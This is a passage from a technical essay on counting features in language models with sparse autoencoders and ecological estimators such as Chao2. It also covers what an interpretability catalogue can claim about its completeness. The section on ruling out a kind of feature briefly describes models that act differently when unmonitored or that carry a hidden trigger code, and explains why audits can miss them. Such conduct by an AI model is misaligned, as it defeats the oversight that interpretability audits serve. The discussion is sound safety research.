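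A layer with $n$ neurons, $n\times n$ weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. With 4,096 neurons and a constant of 1, that is about 2 million. But a layer's activations also contain features that earlier layers computed, so it is better to base their limit on the parameters of the whole network. Llama 3 8B has 4,096-dimensional activations and about 8 billion parameters, which hold 64 billion bits at 8 bits each. By this formula, that is enough for about 2.2 billion features. The illustrative limit from compressed sensing is about two million times higher.

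Two billion is within the range people have proposed for large models, but it isn't a firm upper limit. Shi and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns an architecture that could compute any list in the family, and that one particular list may need far fewer bits. For example, a network that combines colours and shapes by a general rule needn't store a separate description of each coloured shape. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. That seems reasonable if the features are as unrelated as items in an arbitrary list. If many of them follow from a few rules, the network could have more features than the formula's upper limit. It could also have far fewer if most of its parameters are used for something else.

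## Testing the estimators where the number of features is known

Researchers can't check a feature estimate against a real language model because nobody knows how many features the model has. They can check it on synthetic data, where they choose a set of features, mix them into activation vectors, run the SAEs and the estimators on the vectors, and compare the estimates with the number of features they chose.

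### The test procedure

1. Choose a number of features $M$ and give each a random direction in a space with far fewer than $M$ dimensions. Let prevalence fall with rank as a power law, $p_i=c\,i^{-a}$, down to features too rare for the sample to contain them all.
2. Make a second set with the same common features and ten times as many features in total, so that the sets differ only in their rare ones.
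3. Generate activation vectors from each set by switching features on according to their prevalence and adding up their directions, scaled by strength.
4. Apply the estimators to the true record of which features were present on which input. Any error at this stage comes from the estimator.
5. Train SAEs with several dictionary sizes, from well below $M$ to well above it, and several seeds per size. Remove dead latents, match the rest and apply the estimators again. Any extra error comes from the SAEs or the matching.
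6. Double the number of inputs, the number of runs and the dictionary size, one at a time, and repeat.

An estimator of the total passes if its estimate is close to $M$, stays close when the effort doubles, and is about ten times larger for the second set. Chao2 estimates only a lower bound, so it can pass with an estimate below $M$ but not far above it.

The most obvious failure is an estimate that keeps rising with effort. Doubling the effort once may not reveal this. If the discovery curve follows a power law with an exponent of 0.2, each doubling raises the Chao estimate by only about 15%, which is easy to mistake for noise, but five doublings raise it by 100%. An estimate that stays at the wrong number is worse, because nothing would reveal the error on a real network.

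### A finder that makes no mistakes

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of about 20 present per input. In the more realistic of their two datasets, prevalence ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They tested SAEs and didn't apply any species estimators, but we can calculate from the planted prevalences what Chao2 would give on average if a researcher could see which features each input contained.

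| Inputs sampled | Features found | Chao2 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,260 | 2,560 |
| 20,000 | 2,470 | 2,760 |
| 100,000 | 2,920 | 3,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,197 | 3,200 |

Chao2 passes, but it needs a lot of data. Its estimate rises toward 3,200 and settles only when the sample is large enough to contain even the rarest feature about three times. By then the plain count is nearly right too, so Chao2 is most useful with smaller samples. At 100,000 inputs, for example, it makes up about two thirds of the plain count's shortfall. In a real network, the rarest features may be so rare that no sample is large enough to match the last row.

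### What happens with real SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on these vectors, with the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct sparsity (about 20 active per input). On the data with unequal prevalences, all four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the planted features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

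In their simpler dataset, each feature was present on one input in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of them, but still explained about two thirds of the variance.

The table shows what the two-catch formula gives for these recovery figures, assuming that two training runs recover the same features and that none of their other latents match.

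| Planted prevalences | SAE type | Features recovered | Two-catch estimate (truth: 3,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | TopK | 3,197 | 3,200 |
| Equal | BatchTopK | 3 | 3.4 million |
| Unequal | TopK | 1,376 | 7,400 |
| Unequal | The other three types | about 256 | 40,000 |

The proof that Chao's formula estimates a lower bound assumes that every sampled item belongs to the population being counted. An SAE can break this assumption by producing latents that correspond to no planted feature. The formula then counts each unmatched latent as evidence of more unseen features, so the estimate can be far too high. The real overlap between runs could be larger than the overlap assumed in the table, since two runs might learn the same wrong mixtures of features. Running the test would settle whether it is.

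On this data, a discovery curve over text would level off at about 3,200, but only because the researchers chose that dictionary size. The procedure therefore needs dictionaries both smaller and larger than $M$.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has the most developed set of planted features, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 present on an average input. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies, in which a child feature can occur only when its parent does and two features with the same parent never occur together. The remaining features are weakly correlated with each other. The data therefore includes the conditions that lead to absorption, which are missing when features are independent.

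The researchers recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained five types of SAE at that size, with five seeds for each setting, and scored each latent as a detector of the planted feature it resembled most. The score, F1, combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects, and a perfect score is 1. The best type reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

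The SAEs with the best reconstruction were among the worst at recovering features. They choose latents one at a time, picking the one that best explains the part of the vector not yet reconstructed. When the researchers put the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the vectors better but matched the planted features less well.

Detection errors also affect the counts that estimators use. If a latent activates by mistake in one document, a feature that was absent from the sample is counted as a singleton. If a latent fails to activate in one of the two documents that contain its feature, a doubleton is counted as a singleton. Either error can change the Chao2 estimate a good deal.

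*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data and assumes that SAEs with 4,096 latents learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. If that were exactly true, estimates from repeated runs or more text would stay at 4,096, a quarter of the true number. Only larger SAEs would reveal the underestimate, and both studies trained only SAEs with 4,096 latents.

The same work adds two kinds of control that would suit a test of estimators. One is a perfect SAE, whose directions and activations are exactly those of the first 4,096 planted features. The other is a set of deliberately damaged SAEs, including one with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. A good estimator should give sensible results on the perfect SAE, and a researcher should be able to tell from the discovery curves that the damaged SAEs are faulty.

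SynthSAEBench would need a longer tail of rare features for this purpose. Its rarest features occur in about one in 2,000 inputs, so each would appear about five times in 10,000 inputs. The software can generate data with up to a million features, but 100 million samples then take about four hours, compared with about five minutes for the standard set.

### Counting effective features

The estimator tested most on known cases is the effective number of features, $F=e^{H}$, from Bereska and colleagues. It is the Hill number of order 1, calculated from each latent's share of the total activation. If four latents have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, then $H$ is about 0.94 and $F$ is about 2.6, so they count as 2.6 equally active latents. Because the shares depend on how strongly latents activate as well as how often, $F$ can change when a latent becomes stronger, even if no latent appears or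 disappears.

They interpret $F$ as the number of neurons a layer would need to hold the same features without interference. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the actual number of neurons, and a value above 1 means that features must share neurons.

Their first test used 100 tiny networks, each trained to pass 20 features through five neurons. The networks differed in how often the features were present, which affects how many a network stores. The researchers trained SAEs with 40 latents on the five neurons and compared $F$ with a reference value, which they got by applying the same formula directly to the network's weights. The correlation was 0.94, which is good evidence that the measure ranks networks correctly. It gives little evidence about the absolute number, since halving every estimate would not change the correlation.

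The second test checked whether $F$ settles as dictionaries grow. The network had 64 neurons. Each input contained three groups of four bits and a signal indicating one group, and the network reported whether that group contained an odd number of ones. A task this small limits how many meaningful features there can be. The researchers trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents and sparsity penalties from 0.01 to 10.

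With a penalty of at least 0.1, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, $F$ kept growing across all the dictionary sizes they tried, which they attribute to feature splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

The plateau is encouraging, but it depends on choosing a suitable penalty. In the puzzle network, the researchers could recognise continued growth as an error because they knew the task was small. In a language model, growth under a weak penalty might be due to splitting and a plateau under a strong one might be due to suppression, and there is no known feature count to check either result against.

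A third experiment comes closer to testing the absolute number of features. The researchers took small transformers, compiled from written programs that reverse or sort a short sequence, and compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The count settled at 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting, and transformers that learned the tasks from scratch gave the same numbers. Performance fell once the networks had fewer dimensions than effective features. The measure therefore identified a real limit in these cases, and the researchers suggest it might give meaningful absolute counts in such constrained settings.

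On Pythia-70M, they used a public SAE with 32,768 latents for an early layer of 512 neurons. About 21,000 latents were active in their sample, and these amounted to 5,600 effective features, or 11 times the number of neurons. A figure caption in the same paper gives about 10,000 for this layer, or 20 times the number of neurons. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Neither number estimates richness. If the shares followed Zipf's law exactly, a network with 10,000 features would have about 740 effective features, and a network with a million would have about 10,900. Converting $F$ into a total therefore requires knowing the shape of the tail.

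The measure is more useful for comparing networks under identical settings, as Bereska and colleagues recommend. When a small network learning modular arithmetic suddenly began to generalise, its effective count dropped sharply. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the count by up to half in networks trained on the three puzzles. Training image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs raised the count by up to a factor of two on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten.

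### Untrained networks as a control

Synthetic data shows whether an estimator finds features that exist. Researchers also need to test it when there is little to find. A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so the discovery curve of a trained model should differ clearly from that of an untrained copy.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE, and in many settings the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance only in a further control, where the researchers replaced each token's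 embedding (its vector at the network's input) with new random noise every time the token appeared.

One likely reason is that text is already a sparse mixture of features before it reaches the network. If an input vector is $\sum_i f_i\mathbf{w}_i$, multiplying it by any weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

$$\mathbf{W}\sum_i f_i\mathbf{w}_i=\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{w}_i)$$

The strengths $f_i$ stay the same and only the directions change, so an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, random layers with a nonlinearity also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes.

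An untrained network still represents some features, such as which word it has just received, so using one as a control helps separate these from the features that training adds. Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

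In the GPT-2 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs for the random copy had so few stable latents that a Chao-type estimate could well be higher for it than for the trained model, so subtracting one estimate from the other would be meaningless. It is better to compare the two discovery curves by how many kinds of latent reappear in most runs, and how that number grows with dictionary size.

Resampling the weights to keep the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix gives a stricter control than using the model's initial weights. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs for the resampled copies resembled the trained model's SAEs more closely than SAEs for the initial weights did. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything else would show how many of the counted kinds come from the embeddings alone.

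Korznikov and colleagues ran another control, in which they randomised the SAE but not the language model. On Gemma 2 2B, they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction throughout training. The latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Two such SAEs with different starting directions would probably share few latents, so pooling them would nearly double the catalogue, and most of the new entries would look meaningful. Discarding latents that lack a good explanation therefore won't remove the false entries from a count.

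### How far the results carry over to real models

A failure on synthetic data is more informative than a success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test because the planted features are linear directions, as SAEs assume, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. Likewise, an estimator that gets the wrong number when every feature has a fixed direction and a known prevalence shouldn't be trusted when features are curved and their prevalences are unknown.

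There is some evidence that success on synthetic data also carries over to language models, at least for comparisons between SAEs. The benchmark reproduces several patterns from language models, including the gap between SAEs and trained classifiers and the poor match between reconstruction and feature quality. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training learns rare features slowly because they are seldom active, and they designed a method to compensate. It found rare features better on SynthSAEBench, and in their tests on Gemma 2 2B it also beat the standard SAEs at detecting and editing concepts.

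Their method kept improving on Gemma as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the standard SAEs mostly levelled off. So the training method can cause a plateau even when larger dictionaries could still be useful. But these scores measure the quality of latents, and no experiment on Gemma can show whether a count of its features is right.

Benchmark designers also have to guess the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a number at which the feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a network the size of Gemma 2 2B. This imitates the interference between features, but the overlap grows so slowly with the number of features that it hardly constrains the total. In the same space, going from 10 million features to a billion increases the typical largest overlap by only about 13%. The researchers also warn of "unknown unknowns",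 properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

A researcher could make the test more relevant by adjusting the synthetic data until its discovery curves for text, seeds and dictionary size all match the real model's at once. The estimator's error on that data would then be a reasonable guide to its error on the model. But if planted sets of 100,000 and 10 million features both reproduce the real curves, the curves can't show which number is closer to the truth.

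## What a discovery curve allows one to say about a catalogue's completeness

Researchers who publish a feature catalogue usually want to say how complete it is, even if they can't estimate the total number of features. They may mean that the dictionary accounts for most of the activation, that every concept on some list has a latent, that they have found most of the features, or that the network has no feature of a certain kind. Each claim needs different evidence, and a catalogue can meet one of these standards while falling far short of another.

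### Accounting for most of the activation

The evidence for this claim is reconstruction error. Under the formula for GPT-4, an SAE with 16 million latents and 64 active per token leaves about 26% of the variance unexplained.

A good score here does depend on what the SAE has learned. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of satellite images, where each vector describes a ten-metre square of land. For comparison, they trained an SAE whose decoder directions were random and frozen. On one of their two embedding datasets, the ordinary SAEs left about an eighth as much variance unexplained as the SAE with the random decoder.

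The percentage also depends on how researchers define it. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation vector. Gao and colleagues divide it by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. If the average activation makes up 80% of the squared length, a dictionary that scores 74% by the second definition scores about 95% by the first. A dictionary with no latents, which always outputs the average activation, scores 80% by the first definition.

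Neither score limits the number of missing features, since a small error can hide billions of rare ones.

### Covering a named list

About 60% of London boroughs had a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. This is a simple proportion because the boroughs are a named list of known length. A team can estimate the share for a longer list by sampling. If it draws 200 entries at random from an encyclopedia and finds latents for 120 of them, then about 60% of all the entries have latents, give or take seven percentage points.

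Benson and colleagues compared features with 159 classes from published maps, such as "tree cover" and "cropland". They counted a feature as aligned with a class if its activation separated pixels of that class from other pixels with a score of at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their SAEs covered between 111 and 146 of the classes, while the raw embedding covered 151 and principal component analysis covered 153.

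The raw embedding did well because each of its dimensions responds to many things. On one dataset, the researchers sorted the classes into 20 groups. A typical dimension aligned with 12 of them, while 88% of SAE features aligned with at most one. A full score on a list of concepts therefore doesn't show that each concept has its own feature.

A larger dictionary also tends to score higher by chance, because each class has more entries that might happen to match it. A dictionary of random directions covered about 16 classes with 64 entries and about 133 with 1,024, which is within the range of the trained SAEs. A claim about a named list therefore needs to include the score of a random dictionary of the same size. Even then, the claim applies only to concepts that someone thought to list.

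### Finding most of the features

A discovery curve can provide evidence against a catalogue's completeness, but not for it. In the main example, the collector's 500 species are 80% of the Chao1 estimate. Because Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the total, 80% is an estimated upper limit on the share found, and the true share could be 8% or less.

If Chao1 had given 1,250, the collector would have had good reason to think the list was missing more than half of the species. For features, even that conclusion requires checking that the singletons are real, because spurious latents inflate the estimate.

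Some mathematical results do guarantee complete recovery under certain conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that a particular training algorithm recovers every feature with a single meaning if the data come from the statistical model in the proof. The proof does not show whether a language model's activations come from that statistical model.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the catalogue contains most features above some stated prevalence. Haegeman and colleagues calculated such a threshold for species. For a sample of $M$ individuals, they call a species rare if its share is below $1/(50M)$, and they show that the number of rare species has almost no effect on the rarefaction curve as long as their combined share stays the same. For 10,000 observations, the threshold is a share of one in 500,000. It falls as the sample grows, so collecting more observations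 strengthens the claim.

### Ruling out a kind of feature

Safety arguments need a claim that something is absent from the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the Anthropic paper that set much of the agenda for SAE research, expresses the hope that researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features" of a network. This would give them a "universal quantifier", the ability to make statements about every feature, such as that none of them serves to manipulate the user. Enumerating the features would also be a step towards showing that certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation) don't exist.

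In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note, Anthropic researcher Olah (2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim safety researchers want to be able to make. Nobody can test a model on every possible input, but a team could in principle check every feature on a finite list. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes the same strategy of listing all the features and checking whether each is safe, and argues that the strong versions of the hypotheses behind it are probably untrue.

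The claim that a network has no feature for deception requires a complete catalogue, because it covers features that researchers haven't found. Most other uses of a catalogue don't need it to be complete. For example, Bricken and colleagues say a good decomposition would let researchers monitor a particular feature, change the network's behaviour by adjusting one, or show that the network uses some property of its input, all of which involve only features already found.

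If a network has ten million features and a catalogue contains 99.9% of them, ten thousand are still missing. If deception involved 20 particular features and the catalogue missed features at random, it would have about a 98% chance of including all 20. For a catalogue that is 80% complete, the chance would be about 1%. In practice the misses aren't random, because rare features are the most likely to be missing, and a feature that matters only in unusual situations is probably rare.

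Olah notes that machine learning usually deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas a safety claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the training data. A discovery curve also predicts only what to expect on average, in documents from the same source as the sample.

A feature can also be in the catalogue without anyone recognising it. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who build a catalogue for safety topics in *Safe-SAIL*, note that SAE releases typically explain only a small set of their features. To avoid explaining every latent, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) draws 1,000 at random from each dictionary and shows a judge ten passages for each. That is a reasonable way to estimate which kinds of latent are common. But if the judge found no deception latents among 1,000 drawn from a dictionary of 131,072, the dictionary could still contain about 390 of them.

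### The rule of three

The figure of 390 comes from the rule of three, which statisticians use when they have looked for something and never seen it. If a feature has prevalence $p$, the chance that it is inactive on all of $n$ independent inputs is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

The probability that a feature with prevalence $p$ is never active in $n$ inputs falls to 5% when $np=\ln 20\approx3$. So if a feature was never active in $n$ inputs, researchers can be 95% confident that its prevalence is below $3/n$, but they can't rule out any lower prevalence. For the 1,000 latents, the limit is 0.3%, or about 390 of 131,072.

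The limit on how often an unseen feature could be active assumes independent inputs, and tokens from the same document are not independent. He et al. evaluated their SAEs on 50 million held-out tokens. If every token were independent, a latent that never activated on them could be active on at most one token in 17 million. But they cut their training documents to 1,024 tokens, and 50 million tokens is only about 49,000 documents of that length. If only the documents are independent, the latent could be active in as many as one document in 16,000. A network that processed ten million similar documents a day could then activate it in about 600 of them.

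The rule also applies to one feature chosen in advance. If a million features each had a prevalence of exactly $3/n$, about 50,000 of them would be absent from the sample. Being 95% confident that no feature above some prevalence is absent takes a larger multiple, which researchers can work out without knowing the total number of features. If an average document contains $A$ features, at most $A/p$ features can have a prevalence of $p$ or more. The expected number of these that never appear is therefore at most

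$$\frac{A}{p}\,e^{-np}$$

With 200 features per document and a million documents, this falls to 0.05 when $np$ is about 19, so the limit is $19/n$ instead of $3/n$. With 2,000 features per document, the limit is about $21/n$.

Both limits assume that researchers notice the feature whenever it occurs, so they apply only to features that have a latent in the dictionary.

Completeness estimates from a discovery curve also assume that future inputs resemble the sample. Suppose a network has a feature for the belief that nobody is monitoring it, and this feature is active only while the network operates a company's computers unsupervised. The feature could be almost never active on web text, however often it was active in use. A network trained to misbehave only on seeing a particular ten-digit code would be an even harder case, since a random sample of text would almost certainly never contain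 the code.

Researchers can improve their chances of finding a rare feature by choosing which text to examine. A feature present in one ordinary document in ten million might be present in one in 50 documents written to resemble the dangerous situation, and about 150 of those documents would give a 95% chance of seeing it. But this only works for situations researchers have already thought of, and part of the appeal of listing every feature, according to *Toy Models of Superposition*, was that it might catch "unknown unknowns".

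### What a catalogue is complete relative to

A catalogue can be complete only for the kind of text used to build it. For *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 language models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs on text from the same distribution as the models' own training text. They then adjusted copies for the chat versions using prompts from two public datasets and the models' replies. A feature that is active only in long sessions with software tools might be rare in both kinds of text. A feature that depends on something 5,000 tokens earlier could never be active in the training text for Llama Scope, because the passages were too short, although He and colleagues separately tested how well their SAEs handled longer ones.

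Llama Scope has SAEs at 128 places in the network, with two dictionary sizes at each, for a total of about 21 million latents. This total is not an estimate of the number of features in the network, because the same feature can appear at many places and in both sizes. When McDougall and colleagues tried to combine SAEs from several layers, they found latents in different layers that represented roughly the same concept, and had to devise a way to leave out the repeats.

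A network can also spread one feature across latents in several layers, so McDougall and colleagues warn that training SAEs on each layer independently "can give an incomplete picture". Adding up the counts from each layer may therefore include some features many times and miss others.

Different SAE designs can produce different lists of features from the same activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that sparse decompositions are not generally unique unless the dictionary meets certain conditions, such as having no two directions that are too similar, and that researchers don't understand well whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet them. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that an SAE shouldn't be taken to reveal the unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between training runs was nearly constant across the middle layers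 but lower in the early layers and the last one, so the same procedure may give a less complete catalogue there.

Any estimate of completeness also depends on the matching rule, which determines how many distinct kinds the list contains and how many of them are singletons.

### What the makers of catalogues say

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. In 2025 and 2026, other developers mostly reported how much of the network their SAEs were trained on rather than how many features they found.

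On its product page for *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind says the tools break the Gemma model down into "millions of individual components known as features". The technical paper by McDougall and colleagues more carefully calls the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from the features that the network is thought to represent. A reader of the product page could easily mistake the number of latents for the number of features the network represents.

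Google describes *Gemma Scope 2* on its release page as a "comprehensive, open suite". This is a fair description of its range, with SAEs for every layer of five models and dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. Google also compares SAEs to a microscope, which is a better comparison than a list of parts because a microscope is useful without showing everything. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use the collection to debug models and audit AI agents. Debugging can start from whatever latents the SAEs found, but the reliability of an audit that finds nothing depends on what the SAEs missed.

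Gemma Scope 2 also makes it easier for outsiders to check completeness. For four layers of each model, McDougall and colleagues released SAEs trained from different random seeds at one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. Anyone can now measure the overlap between runs, which wasn't possible with the original Gemma Scope because it used a single seed.

Alibaba Cloud says it trained Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for seven Qwen language models, on 500 million tokens "to ensure broad feature coverage". A feature active on one token in a hundred million would appear only about five times in that much text, which may be too few for an SAE to learn it.

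*Less is Enough* (2026), which deals with choosing training examples for language models, uses "coverage" differently from ecologists, to describe which of an SAE's task-relevant latents a set of examples activates. This measure is exact because the SAE defines what there is to cover. A dataset could cover every such latent even if the SAE had missed most of the network's features.

### How ecologists report completeness

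Ecologists often report sample coverage with a confidence interval instead of claiming to have found a certain share of the species. For the main example's coverage of 99%, a standard approximation of the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{s_1\left(1-\frac{s_1}{n}\right)+2s_2}=\frac{\sqrt{99+80}}{10{,}000}\approx0.13\%$$

The 95% interval for coverage therefore runs from about 98.7% to 99.3%, which is much more precise than any estimate of the number of species. For features, the formula would make the interval too narrow, since latents that are active in the same document aren't independent. Researchers could instead resample whole documents many times and measure how much the coverage varies.

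Ecologists also compare places at equal coverage, because equal sample sizes can understate a difference. Suppose one forest has 100 equally common species and another has 200. With 100 observations in each, a collector finds about 63 species in the first forest and 79 in the second, so the second looks only a quarter richer. But the first sample has 63% coverage and the second has 39%. Doubling the second sample raises its coverage to 63% and its count to about 126 species, twice as many as in the first.

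The same correction would help with SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs for Llama 3 8B than for Pythia 160M, so one run covers less of what training can find in the Llama model. Comparing one run from each model would probably understate the difference between them. It would be fairer to add Llama runs until the two coverages matched and then count distinct latents. That count would include only the kinds that make up the covered share of the latents, and either network could still have many rarer kinds.

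### Writing a defensible statement

*Beyond Token Scale* partly shows how to report a catalogue's completeness. Its audit gives the number of validation examples (2,048 pairs), the number of latents sampled (8,192), the minimum support for including a latent (eight) and an effective number of latents. The minimum support probably removes noise, but it also excludes latents seen only once or twice, which are needed to calculate coverage or a Chao estimate.

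A fuller statement would cover these points:

1. Say which of the four claims the evidence is for, and for which network, layer and position within the layer.
2. Describe the text, including its source, the number of independent documents and their maximum length.
3. Give the SAE type, dictionary size, sparsity, training tokens and number of seeds, and the test for dead latents.
4. Give the matching rule, and repeat the count with a stricter and a looser threshold.
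5. Report the singletons, doubletons and sample coverage, with an interval.
6. Call a Chao estimate a lower bound, and show what it was with less effort.
7. Give the prevalence below which the search would probably have missed a feature.
8. Report the same figures for a control, such as an untrained copy of the network.
9. Say how many latents somebody has actually explained, and how.

Here is an invented example of a bad statement: "Our catalogue contains one million features and captures 98% of the model. None of them relates to deception, so the model does not represent deception." It treats latents as features, and the 98% is probably a reconstruction or prediction score, which has little to do with the share of features found. The conclusion holds only if none of the features missing from the catalogue relates to deception.

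A better statement, also invented, might read as follows:

> We trained five TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 20, each with 32,768 latents and 64 active per token. In each run, about 30,000 latents were active somewhere in 100,000 web documents of up to 1,024 tokens. At a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7, the runs contain 58,500 distinct kinds of latent, of which 30,000 appear in one run and 4,500 in two. Sample coverage is 80% (95% interval 79% to 81%), so we expect about a fifth of the latents in a sixth run to be new. The Chao2 lower bound rose from 77,000 kinds with three runs to 139,000 with five, so we do not give a total. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 give 50,000 and 71,000 distinct kinds. All five runs shared 18,000 kinds, compared with almost none for SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the network. We generated explanations automatically for all the kinds, and none mentions deception.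 A latent that was silent on every document could still be active in up to 3 in 100,000 similar ones, and we cannot rule out features that none of the SAEs learned.

The Chao2 estimate rose by about 80% between three runs and five, so it is likely to rise above 139,000 with more runs. A reader who saw only the 58,500 kinds and the coverage of 80% might reasonably have guessed a total of around 73,000.
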